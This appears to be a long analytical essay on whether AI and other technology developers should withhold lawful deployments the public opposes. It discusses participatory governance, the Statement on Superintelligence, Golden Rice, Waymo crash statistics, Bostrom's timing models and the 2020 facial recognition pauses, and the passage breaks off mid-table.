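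In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) applies the point to the AI developer Anthropic, which in January 2026 published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values it wants its Claude models to have. Abiri calls it the most sophisticated document of its kind but says it rests on the company's judgment alone. In 2023 Anthropic had worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to have about 1,000 Americans contribute principles for a model. Their list overlapped with the company's by roughly half, and the model trained on it showed less bias on nine measures and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. According to Abiri, the 2026 constitution does not mention this experiment.

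The experiment shows that a company can ask the public about its rules, but not that asking gives it authority, since a sample of Americans cannot authorize rules for users in dozens of other countries. Abiri's account is also limited because he uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, meaning public acceptance, which a company with a good reputation might have without deserving it. An argument that a company has no standing therefore also needs a claim about who ought to decide.

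In *The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue that the people and communities AI affects have a right to shape and govern it, much as the philosopher Henri Lefebvre claimed that residents have a right to shape their city. This right goes beyond getting an explanation or an appeal and includes influence over AI's objectives and acceptable risks. They argue partly on democratic grounds that decisions affecting the public should include input from those affected. They arrange participation in tiers. In the bottom tier, people are consumers who may fill in a survey. In the next, companies add some user feedback to rules they still control, and above that, government agencies set the guidelines. Mushkani and colleagues warn against "participation-washing", which means inviting people to take part without giving them any power.

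AI companies' writing tends to give the public a smaller role. Barkett compares two 2024 essays on the future of AI, one by Sam Altman of OpenAI and one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He finds that both present the poor and sick people who are to benefit most as recipients, with no part in deciding what the future should be. He read only two essays and did not study how readers responded to them. But his point about accountability does not depend on their response, because voters can remove a government that promises them the wrong future and cannot remove a chief executive.

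The argument that companies lack standing seems to count equally against holding back. A company that withdraws a medical chatbot because of a poll decides for the patients who wanted it. Abiri himself says that whether AI should pick bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO", even though the chief executive in that case was refusing.

Still, holding back is usually easier to reverse than going ahead. If a builder declines to put up a dam, the government can hire someone else or reconsider next year, but once the valley is flooded, the farmers no longer have a say. A company also needs no one's permission to leave a product unsold, while it does owe a justification to people it exposes to risk. Someone who cares only about total well-being will reject that distinction, since on that view a patient's death is equally bad whether a treatment caused it or would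 have prevented it.

The comparison with the builder also fails in some cases. If no other company can supply the product, a developer that refuses to release it comes close to deciding the matter permanently. If people already rely on the product, withdrawing it also imposes a change on them. The people who would have benefited are members of the public too, so their losses count against holding back. The developer's lack of standing is therefore a reason to keep the decision open until someone with authority can make it, which favors delaying a launch over permanently withdrawing a product afterward.

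The claim also needs a threshold, because ordinary companies constantly change other people's lives. A supermarket that puts a town's bakery out of business has no democratic mandate, and few people think it needs one. Abiri would require publicly made rules for systems that have a real effect on what people can say and who sees it, on their opportunities, or on legal and official decisions about them. He would require less of other systems.

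### A reason, a presumption or a veto

Suppose a company plans to sell schools software that reads children's emotions from their faces. Parents across the country understand how it works, and most of them oppose it. Their opposition could limit the company in three ways.

Public opposition might be one reason against the sale, which the company could decide is outweighed by the expected gains in learning. It might create a presumption against the sale, so that the company has to hold back unless it can show an outside party that the harms are small or that the benefits justify them. Or it might be a veto, which stops the sale whatever the benefits.

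A presumption keeps the decision open to argument and makes the company persuade someone who doesn't share its interest. A veto is too strong. If any exposed person could use it, it would bring back the stalemate Hansson described, and if it took a majority, the majority could take things away from others out of mere dislike. Most people in a country might oppose an app that helps refugees fill in asylum claims, for example, and that would be a poor reason to withdraw it. Treating opposition as one more item to weigh is too weak for serious risks, because the company would do the weighing and has money at stake.

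Imposing an unfair risk is wrong even if nobody has noticed it, but public opposition also matters because it bears on consent. A company that has not asked people usually assumes they would agree if asked, and broad, informed opposition is good evidence that they would not.

This also addresses Dare's doubt that acceptance has moral force of its own, because the argument doesn't depend on acceptance having such force. The moral reasons to hold back are the unfairness of the risk and the company's lack of authority, and opposition shows that the company can't assume agreement.

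The word "broad" causes a problem, however, because Oberdiek's test and Hansson's rule both protect individuals. Under either, one person with a grave complaint counts even if everyone else is content. Breadth matters to the other half of the argument, about who may decide, because authority in a democracy depends on numbers. The illustrators therefore have a strong complaint about the burden but little claim to decide for the country. The many people who merely dislike AI art bear hardly any burden, though they have more of a claim to decide, through their legislature. The case for holding back is strongest when a large part of the public bears a severe risk.

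### The Statement on Superintelligence

The clearest attempt to make public agreement a condition of building AI, the Statement on Superintelligence, concerns a risk of that kind. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, released it on October 22, 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would be lifted only if scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and if there was also "strong public buy-in".

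The signatories were unusually varied, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, an AI adviser to the pope, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, among them researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

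The Statement differs from the four-step argument in calling for a government prohibition instead of restraint by companies, so it avoids the objection that holding back is just another private choice. It covers development as well as deployment. It also requires public buy-in, so a mostly undecided public would stop a developer that the four-step argument would let proceed. Because both conditions must be met, the prohibition would stay in force as long as the public did not want superintelligence, even if scientists agreed it was safe.

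Descriptions of the Statement often left this part out. The opening sentence of Fortune's report (2025) mentioned only the demand that the technology be safe and controllable. The AI scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures".

In a poll of Americans that the institute released alongside the Statement, 64 percent thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed it would be safe and controllable, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the last figure to claim that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because anyone who was unsure or wanted light regulation would also fall outside the 5 percent. The 64 percent is the better figure, but it measures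 support for the safety condition and doesn't show how many people would still oppose a superintelligence that scientists considered safe.

Dean Ball was the Statement's most prominent critic. In *Superintelligence*, his debate with Tegmark on The Cognitive Revolution, he argued that no legislature could define superintelligence without also banning systems that people would want, such as one that solves the outstanding problems of mathematics and speeds up science. Researchers can't show that a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, he said, so a ban would have to exempt some approved group. That group would hold a monopoly, perhaps as a worldwide government cartel, which could itself be dangerous. He also doubted that governments would cooperate enough to enforce a ban.

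The definition is a weakness. The Statement's preamble describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's press release uses "most", so a system could meet the press release's description long before the preamble's.

Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. Governments could require AI companies, like drug companies, to show independent experts that a product's harms are small enough and that its benefits justify them. Ball answered that this was a licensing system instead of a ban, and that aviation regulators don't ask manufacturers to prove that a plane will never crash. Tegmark's version is easier to put into law, but it leaves the decision to independent experts and omits the Statement's second condition, the public's agreement.

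Others defended the Statement as a declaration of principle. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it, described the exchange between Tegmark and Ball in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Tegmark argued that people were right to call for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball replied that child labor laws are far easier to put into practice. Mowshowitz wrote that Ball's alternative seemed to be to let companies build superintelligence as soon as they could, and that few people would sign a statement supporting that either.

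One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions. Probably few have, and a general rule requiring public buy-in would have blocked many technologies that people came to value. But the first cellphones mostly affected their buyers, and society could have given them up, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control would affect everyone at once and leave no chance to reconsider.

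How a developer gets the public to agree also matters. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalled hearing there that the company needed to sell the public on artificial general intelligence, or people would get angry and stop it. Agreement won by advertising doesn't show that people understand and accept the risk, and the Statement has no test for distinguishing that kind of agreement from informed acceptance.

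### Which deployments the argument reaches

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts the people a risk concerns into those exposed to it, those who benefit and those who decide. These roles help show whether the argument applies to a product. Someone who takes up rock climbing holds all three and doesn't need protection from their own choice. The argument for holding back applies most strongly when the people exposed neither benefit much nor decide, and when the possible harm is severe and irreversible.

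| Deployment | Who is exposed | Can they avoid it? | Can anyone undo it? | Force of informed opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system that might escape human control | Everyone | No | Perhaps not | Strong presumption against |
| Cameras that identify people in the street | Everyone who passes | Only by staying away | Partly, though the records may survive | Presumption against |
| Software that screens job applicants | Applicants | Rarely | Yes, except for the jobs already lost | Strong reason, weaker if applicants can appeal to a person |
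| A companion chatbot for adults | Mostly its users | Yes | Mostly | Slight |

The verdicts in the last column are matters of judgment, and those in the middle rows could change. Much of the complaint about identification cameras would go away if a town installed them after a fair vote and deleted the records each night. If screening software became so common that a flaw in one product shut the same people out of every job they applied for, the harm would be severe as well as hard to avoid.

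The argument barely applies to the companion chatbot, because its users chose it and can stop using it. Millions of people may find it sad or distasteful that anyone wants it, but their disapproval is not a risk the company has imposed on them. If polls alone could make the company withdraw it, the majority would be deciding how other adults spend their free time.

The important condition is that the users really are willing adults. Children may get around the age check, and some users may become so dependent on the chatbot that it is no longer clear they could stop. A product can also become compulsory after launch. An adult who tries a writing assistant at home has accepted its faults, but her colleagues have not if their employer then requires everyone to use it and records what they type.

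## The argument from benefit for deploying anyway

When a developer withholds a product because the public objects, people the product would have helped go without it. If driverless taxis crash less often than human drivers, for example, keeping them off the road means some people will be injured in crashes the taxis would have avoided. Defenders of deployment argue that these people matter too, and that other people's disapproval doesn't change what they are owed.

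1. The deployment would prevent serious harm.
2. Forgoing it leaves identifiable people worse off than they would have been.
3. Opposition by others does not cancel what the developer owes to those people.
4. If one developer abstains, another will supply the product.

The conclusion is that the developer may launch a lawful product the public opposes, and perhaps that it ought to.

The second and fourth premises weaken each other. If a rival would start the same taxi service next month, abstaining protects nobody for long, but passengers also lose only a month of service. A developer can't claim both that its restraint would lead to many deaths and that it would make no difference. It can claim that restraint would lead to some deaths until a rival caught up, and would achieve nothing lasting.

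The word "identifiable" also makes the premise too strict. If a taxi service prevents ten serious injuries in a year, nobody can name the ten people who would have been hurt, just as nobody can say which rejected applicants were rejected because of faulty software. The premise needs only a group whose members are at real risk.

### Duties to help

Beneficence is the moral reason, or duty, to help others. Kant called the duty to help people in need imperfect because it leaves some choice about whom to help, when and how much, unlike a perfect duty, such as keeping a promise, which leaves none. If a company's duty to help is imperfect, the company can withhold one useful product without wronging the people who wanted it, much as someone who gives to famine relief instead of cancer care doesn't wrong cancer patients.

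Some duties to help leave much less choice. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Few people would excuse a passerby for walking on because he gave to charity last week. The harm is grave, he is the one there, and helping would only muddy his clothes. A developer with the only reliable tool for spotting sepsis early is in a similar position, unlike one whose product writes advertising copy.

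Even an urgent duty to help doesn't settle what a developer may do to other people. A surgeon may not take one patient's kidney by force to save another. The third premise is true, because disapproval alone doesn't cancel a duty to help. But it doesn't show that the developer may deploy, because the objectors may have claims of their own. If they object because the system endangers them, the developer has to justify the danger to them, and the number of people who benefit isn't enough to do that. If they only dislike the product, their objection counts for little against a saved life.

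### The freedom of willing users

An adult who enjoys a companion chatbot can object to losing it even if the chatbot prevents no harm. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain adults only to prevent harm to others, and he feared the pressure of public opinion as much as the law. A campaign to shame a company into withdrawing a harmless product is pressure of this kind.

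The appeal to users' freedom is a better argument against a ban than against a company's own decision to stop offering a product. A bakery that closes disappoints its customers but doesn't violate their freedom, because they never had a right to its bread. The argument also covers only the people who choose the product, and not, for example, a cyclist riding beside a driverless taxi.

### Whether someone else will do it

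The substitution argument depends partly on a prediction that someone else will step in, which would have been wrong for the Brent Spar and Monsanto's engineered wheat. The prediction is more plausible for software that several companies know how to build. Even then, buyers may not find an equal replacement at once, as police forces learned to varying degrees after the facial recognition pauses of 2020. Because a substitute may also be worse, a careful developer can argue for launching before a careless one takes the market. That is a respectable argument if the developer really is more careful, though most developers think they are.

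The moral part of the argument is harder. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons. A laboratory offers him a job developing them, and if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams thought that a theory on which George obviously should accept the job overlooks something about a person's responsibility for what he himself does.

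The likelihood that a rival will deploy anyway matters to some reasons for holding back but not to others. If a developer abstains to protect people from a risk, and a rival will impose the same risk next week, that reason no longer applies. If it abstains because it has no standing to decide for everyone, the rival's launch doesn't give it that standing. If five companies each launch because they expect the other four to, they make their own prediction come true. A company that would prefer all five to wait can ask the government for a rule that binds them all.

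### Golden Rice

Defenders of deployment often cite Golden Rice because its inventors set out to help some of the poorest children in the world. Too little vitamin A weakens a child's immune system and can cause blindness. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) put the number of deficient children under five at more than 125 million. Between 250,000 and 500,000 children went blind from the deficiency each year, and more than half of them died within a year of losing their sight.

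Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. The scientists Ingo Potrykus in Switzerland and Peter Beyer in Germany added genes that make the grain produce it too, which turns the grain yellow. They donated the technology to poor farmers in developing countries, according to PhilRice's *Malusog Rice*. PhilRice, the Philippine government's rice research institute, has led the effort to grow the crop there. The seed company Syngenta kept the commercial rights, but farmers may replant what they harvest, so the complaint against Monsanto's sterile seed doesn't apply.

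On August 8, 2013, more than 400 farmers and campaigners tore up a trial plot of Golden Rice southeast of Manila. Mongabay's *Is the genetically modified, nutrient-rich Golden Rice as safe as promised* (2023) describes their reasons. Fernando de Chavez, one of their leaders, grows at least five traditional varieties and fears that cross-pollination or mixed seed would contaminate them and leave small farmers dependent on Golden Rice. MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, argues that squash, sweet potatoes and leafy vegetables contain far more beta-carotene than Golden Rice does. The president of the country's society of nutritionists agreed that the government should promote vegetables. But she said that rice can provide 80 percent or more of a poor household's calories, and that a family that can afford nothing else would be better off if its rice contained vitamin A.

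These objectors had more at stake than the German drivers who boycotted Shell, because some of them would grow their own crops near the new crop. The young children who lacked vitamin A had even more at stake, and they had no organization to represent them.

Regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States judged Golden Rice safe to eat in 2018, and Philippine regulators did so in December 2019. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial planting, according to PhilRice. Growers planted 47 hectares in the 2023 dry season, and PhilRice was aiming for 500,000 hectares by 2028.

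MASIPAG, Greenpeace Southeast Asia and others had meanwhile gone to court. On April 17, 2024, the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the planting permit because of a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crop's effects, the journalist Jane Bautista reported. Much of the decision, *CA-G.R. SP No. 00038*, concerns supervision. After questioning scientists and officials together, the judges concluded that no agency was independently monitoring the crop. The regulator relied on the institute that had developed it, on scientific literature and on consumers reporting illness. Witnesses for the side defending the permit answered that the assessors had found no health risk, so there was nothing to monitor. The judges also found that the committee endorsing a field trial in Isabela province had no locally elected official when PhilRice applied in 2017, although the rules required one. An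 official joined in 2019.

Regulators could fix both faults without changing the rice. Fifty members of the national science academy backed a statement objecting to the delay, according to NAST PHL's *766 more National Scientists, Academicians, and top scientists* (2024). PhilRice appealed, but the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025 and the ban remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The ruling hasn't blocked every such crop. In April 2026 the Philippines approved a different engineered rice, high in iron and zinc, as ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports.

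### Counting the years lost to delay

Agricultural economists Wesseler and Zilberman estimated that India lost about 2 million healthy life-years because of a ten-year delay, or 1.4 million after discounting later years by 3 percent annually. They assumed that farmers could have had the rice from 2002. They also used the pessimistic scenario from earlier research, in which the rice would save about 204,000 healthy life-years annually, or roughly 9 percent of the 2.3 million or so that India lost each year to early death and disability from vitamin A deficiency.

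They then asked what could make a government turn down such a bargain. In present value, the program was worth about $2.76 billion to India. Suppose officials fear some further, irreversible cost. They think there is an even chance that the fear is groundless, and they expect to find out in about ten years. Waiting then has a value of its own, because they can still introduce the rice if the fear proves false:

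$2.76 billion × 0.5 × 0.77 ≈ $1.07 billion

The 0.5 is the chance that the fear is groundless, and the 0.77 allows for the benefits coming later. Introducing the rice immediately is better only if the feared cost is below the difference, about $1.7 billion. India didn't introduce it, so Wesseler and Zilberman inferred that officials must have perceived a cost at least that large, and took this as a measure of the opposition's power.

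The estimates of 1.4 million life-years and $1.7 billion both assume the rice was ready to plant. If India had no good variety, its government wasn't rejecting anything, and the delay isn't evidence of what officials feared.

Glenn Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover, a rice researcher, made this objection in 2016 about the Philippines, where breeding was most advanced. Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* quotes Stone's conclusion that opponents "have not been the problem". Breeders were struggling to make the rice yield as well as the varieties farmers already grew, and nobody had yet submitted it for approval. The 2013 raid had destroyed one small plot out of many. Meanwhile, the Philippines had used supplements, fortified food and other means to cut the rate of vitamin A deficiency among children from about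 40 percent in 2003 to 15 percent in 2008.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the crop by 2002 and that regulation had caused much of the delay in breeding. Regulators approve one gene insertion at a time, so developers worked step by step, breeding a single insertion into local varieties. Testing many insertions in parallel would have been faster, but the rules made it very expensive. They added that India had the scientists to develop the crop but didn't consider it because of opposition at home. They agreed that affordable alternatives would make Golden Rice unnecessary, but pointed out that vitamin A deficiency persisted in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

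The reply is sound but incomplete. Strict rules can delay a crop even if nobody destroys a field trial, and evidence from Philippine test plots doesn't settle what India could have done. But the 2002 date was a forecast, and experts are often too hopeful about progress in their own field. The 1999 prototype also contained less beta-carotene than later lines. The opposition probably led to the loss of some years of healthy life, but attributing the whole decade of delay to it overstates the loss, and nobody has worked out by how much.

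An approved crop also has to reach the children who need it. Stone and Glover later surveyed and interviewed more than 115 rice farmers in a major Philippine rice-growing region. Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020) reports that the project still needed a company to grow seed in quantity, and that Stone saw no clear path from there to poor children. A much-cited feeding trial in China suggested that a small daily portion would supply most of the vitamin A a child needs. The journal later retracted the study over doubts about ethical approval and whether families had given full consent, which removed a central piece of evidence for the crop.

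A newer estimate is larger and has the same weakness. *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (Olvera, 2026) calculates that the campaign against the rice caused about 106,000 child deaths in eleven countries between 2006 and 2024, with a range from 71,000 to 141,000. The estimate is proportional to how much vitamin A cuts child mortality, and the range comes from trials suggesting a cut of 12 to 24 percent. The range therefore leaves out doubts about when the rice would have been ready, how many farmers would have grown it, and how much of the delay the campaigners caused.

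People soon turned such numbers into accusations. Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) presents Olvera's estimate as a fact about who caused the deaths. Scientific American's earlier *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* did much the same with the estimate for India. The accusation is most plausible for the period after April 2024, when the Philippines had approved the rice and growers had seed but a lawsuit stopped them, though that delay is far shorter and limited to one country.

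### Robotaxis

The harm from delay is much easier to estimate for driverless taxis, because they already share streets with human drivers. A peer-reviewed study by researchers at Waymo, the largest American operator, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) compares Waymo's crashes with human crash rates calculated from police-reported crashes and miles driven. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo had 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists.

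Waymo has since reported on about four times as many miles. EVwire's *Waymo safety update* gives the company's figures for 220 million miles through March 2026, and the approximate numbers of crashes can be calculated from them by division.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Waymo's crashes | Human drivers, same miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 94% | 45 | about 3 | about 48 |
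| Airbag deployment | 82% | 306 | about 70 | about 370 |
| Any injury | 82% | 707 | about 155 | about 860 |

Waymo employs the people who made these comparisons and gains from the results, so an outside check is valuable. Researchers working with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, counted only crashes that police would probably have recorded, since human drivers often don't report minor bumps. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* puts Waymo's crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same places. The company found a larger gap, but it measured injuries rather than all reportable crashes. Both results suggest that the car is considerably safer than a human driver.

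These figures are much weaker evidence about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause only two or three deaths over 220 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison.

The benefit also varies by city. According to Waymo, human drivers in San Francisco have 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles, and its own cars have 0.02. Its figures for Phoenix are 0.10 and 0.01. At a million miles a week in each city, the service would prevent about 19 such crashes a year in San Francisco and about 5 in Phoenix. A company that cites its national average to a particular city could therefore overstate or understate the benefit there.

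Public trust has lagged behind the safety record. In a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring group, 13 percent of drivers said they would trust a self-driving car enough to ride in one, and about six in ten said they were afraid to. Many of them had presumably never ridden in one, and the survey asked about self-driving cars in general, including those of companies with worse safety records than Waymo's. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented the car's safety. General Motors later abandoned the service, while Waymo continued to operate.

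New York State didn't allow companies to run commercial taxis without a human driver. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing a limited number outside New York City if companies first showed local support, which would in effect have made a social license a condition of the legal one. Taxi drivers fought the plan, and she withdrew it in February because the legislature didn't support it. Waymo therefore had no lawful deployment there to forgo.

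The crash figures justify the claim that fewer people get hurt when Waymo's cars replace human-driven cars in cities like those where they now operate. The complaint about imposed risk also loses much of its force, because pedestrians and cyclists, who never chose the service, are among those who benefit. The evidence contradicts opponents who still argue that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

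A taxi driver who will lose her income can object without disputing the figures, because the injuries prevented don't compensate her. The figures also leave out passengers who would otherwise have taken the subway. Moving them into cars, even very safe ones, may add to injuries on the street, which matters more in New York than in Phoenix. And the figures don't show that Waymo should decide the matter for New York, whose legislature was considering it. The company can fairly show legislators how many injuries would likely result from another year's delay.

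### Slowing AI as a cost in lives

Some writers extend the argument from particular products to AI as a whole. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests heavily in AI, wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called it a form of murder when people die because someone stopped the AI that would have saved them. His examples of what AI could fix included car crashes and pandemics.

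The robotaxi record supports the modest part of this claim, that delaying a system that prevents injuries means some people are hurt who wouldn't have been. But the claim doesn't hold for AI in general, because the term covers such different systems. Holding back a tool that reads schoolchildren's emotions doesn't slow a cancer drug, unless the two share research or funding. Andreessen also counts only the lives AI would save, not those it might take. And murder normally requires an intention to kill, which a legislator who votes to delay a product doesn't have, even if the vote proves a terrible mistake.

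Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew wide attention to the dangers of AI far beyond human ability, makes a more careful case. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is aging and disease, which will kill nearly everyone now alive. He takes a person-affecting stance, counting only the interests of people who already exist.

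His simplest model compares life expectancies. Suppose people alive today have about 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would cure aging and raise that to about 1,400. If p is the chance that it kills everyone, launching gives an expected 1,400 × (1 − p) years, which is more than 40 when p is below about 97 percent. Later models include safety research that makes waiting worthwhile, a preference for earlier benefits, and a declining value for each extra year of life. High risks are often still worth taking in these models, though much depends on the numbers chosen. For many of those choices, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

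The 97 percent figure drew much of the criticism. One critic said the calculation justified a deal in which 97 percent of people die so that 3 percent can live much longer. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that he built later models because the first leaves out so much. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, another reader predicted that people would quote the calculation in support of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting stance as correct, but thought it could be one part of a more complicated view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom read the paper as mostly favoring a rush and called such a position abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom, who is 58, is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom counts,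 and fears dying in an AI catastrophe before 65.

The surgery comparison leaves out the patient's consent, and a developer that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone. Bostrom accepted in the discussion that people care about things other than expected years of life, such as the world not ending. If most people understood the odds and still preferred to wait, a calculation that launching would benefit them would be a poor reason to overrule them. But some people would object to waiting, including those with fatal illnesses and no other hope, and waiting would impose a choice on them too.

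### Launching now or waiting two years

A developer that expects opposition may choose between launching now and first spending time winning people over. Suppose its system would prevent 100 injuries a year over the next ten years. If the developer waits two years to win acceptance, 200 injuries occur that the system would have prevented. Launching now avoids those injuries if all goes well, but there is a probability p of a backlash that bans the system for five years, during which 500 preventable injuries occur. The expected number of preventable injuries from launching now is therefore 500p, which is less than 200 only if p is below 0.4.

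The threshold is the two-year wait divided by the five-year ban. The number of injuries prevented each year cancels out, so the threshold is the same whether a system prevents 100 or 100,000. A developer can't use this model to argue that its product is too important to wait for, because a larger benefit increases the loss from a ban in the same proportion as the loss from waiting.

The most doubtful assumption is that waiting two years prevents a ban. If a backlash could still lead to one afterward, with probability r, the expected loss from waiting is 200 + 500r, and waiting is better only if it lowers the probability of a ban by more than 0.4.

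| Chance of a ban if launched now | Chance after waiting | Expected cost of launching now | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 150 | 200 | Launch |
| 0.6 | 0 | 300 | 200 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 300 | 350 | Launch |

In the last row, waiting halves the chance of a ban and is still the worse choice. Whether a two-year wait would reduce that chance further depends on whether the developer uses the time to change what people object to. Golden Rice spent many years in development and review, and a court still revoked its permit. But the judges objected to missing monitoring and a badly composed committee, which two years of the right work could have fixed.

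The model also assumes that the ban comes right after the launch and that nobody else supplies the product. A ban that began in the ninth year would result in at most 200 extra injuries within the ten-year period. If a rival were ready to supply the product, waiting would result in fewer than 200, but a backlash against one company can also shut down its rivals, an effect the first company's calculation leaves out. The developer could also launch only in the places that wanted the system. If that prevented 40 injuries a year, waiting two years elsewhere would result in 120 extra injuries instead of 200, and the threshold for p would fall to 0.24.

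The figure of 100 injuries is a guess before launch. If the system might cause more injuries than it prevents, a small trial during the two years could reveal this, and the wait would have a value that the model leaves out. Wesseler and Zilberman assigned the same value to an official's wait to learn whether a fear is justified. The probability p is also a guess, made by a company that wants to launch.

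Adding up injuries ignores who suffers them and who loses work or privacy so that others are safer. It also treats opponents only as people who might cause a ban. A developer that waits only because p is above 0.4 would launch as soon as its opponents lost the power to stop it, even if it had not answered their objections.

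## Facial recognition: the 2020 pauses and what followed

Between June 8 and June 11, 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced that they would stop selling facial recognition or keep it from the police. American police could lawfully use it, except in about half a dozen cities that had banned it. Two weeks earlier, a Minneapolis police officer had murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and the protests that followed had linked the technology to police racism. This is the best-known case of AI developers forgoing a lawful deployment, and enough time has passed to see its effects.

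Facial recognition software turns a photo of a face into a string of numbers, called a faceprint, and measures how similar two faceprints are. A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it compares one face with one stored faceprint. Police usually use the software for a harder task, comparing a photo of an unknown suspect with a large collection, such as old arrest photos. The software returns every face whose similarity score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold returns fewer innocent people but misses more of the people the police are looking for.

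### The evidence behind the protest

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft published *Gender Shades*, which tested how well three companies' software could tell men from women in 1,270 photos of African and European members of parliament. IBM's product was wrong about almost 35 percent of darker-skinned women and less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men, according to Consumer Reports. The study showed that developers had neglected darker faces, but it did not measure how often a police search would pick out the wrong person.

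In December 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, published tests of 189 algorithms on millions of photos. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched photos of two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the people were Asian or African American as when they were white. The gap was much smaller for some of the most accurate algorithms. Amazon had not submitted its product, Rekognition, for testing.

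In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Nearly 40 percent of the 28 were people of color, who made up about a fifth of Congress. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80 percent, while the company advised police to use 99 percent.

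Both sides had a point. Checking 535 members against 25,000 photos takes about 13.4 million comparisons, so 28 wrong matches is an error rate of about two in a million. That rate is very low, but it still falsely linked one member in 19 to an arrest. At the same rate, a single search of 12 million photos would return about 25 wrong people. A stricter threshold would have removed many of these errors, but police departments didn't have to set one.

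These results are out of date. In NIST's continuing tests, the best algorithms miss the right person in well under 1 percent of searches, even among 12 million people, when the photos are good police portraits. But detectives often have only a blurred frame from a shop camera, and their department may not have bought the best algorithm. In December 2025 the British government released a test of the software that police there used to search their national database. At a low match threshold, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match for 5.5 percent of Black faces, 4 percent of Asian faces and 0.04 percent of white faces.

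Someone who opposes police use of facial recognition only because it cannot tell Black people apart is relying on a claim that is out of date for the best products but still true of some that police have used. Buolamwini also told a Washington Post columnist in 2020 that governments and companies could use the technology in biased ways even if it worked, for example by pointing more cameras at minority neighborhoods. Better accuracy does not address that objection, and it makes tracking people at a protest easier.

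Campaigners had pressed Amazon for two years before the pause. In 2018 the ACLU revealed that Amazon was selling Rekognition to police, and nearly 100 organizations then asked the company to stop selling it to governments (ACLU 2020). Some Amazon employees made a similar demand in a letter to Jeff Bezos, then chief executive. In 2019 a shareholder proposal to ban such sales won 2.4 percent of the vote. Shareholders voted on several more proposals about surveillance on May 27, 2020, two weeks before the pause (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*). Crockford and Takei, reviewing the pauses for the ACLU in May 2021, noted that Amazon and Microsoft had rejected the campaign's demands and kept selling to governments.

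The technical evidence was therefore complete by the end of 2019, but Amazon had not changed its policy in response. The new factor in June 2020 was the size and anger of the protests.

### What each company promised

News reports grouped the three announcements together, but the commitments were quite different.

| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | June 8, 2020 | June 10, 2020 | June 11, 2020 |
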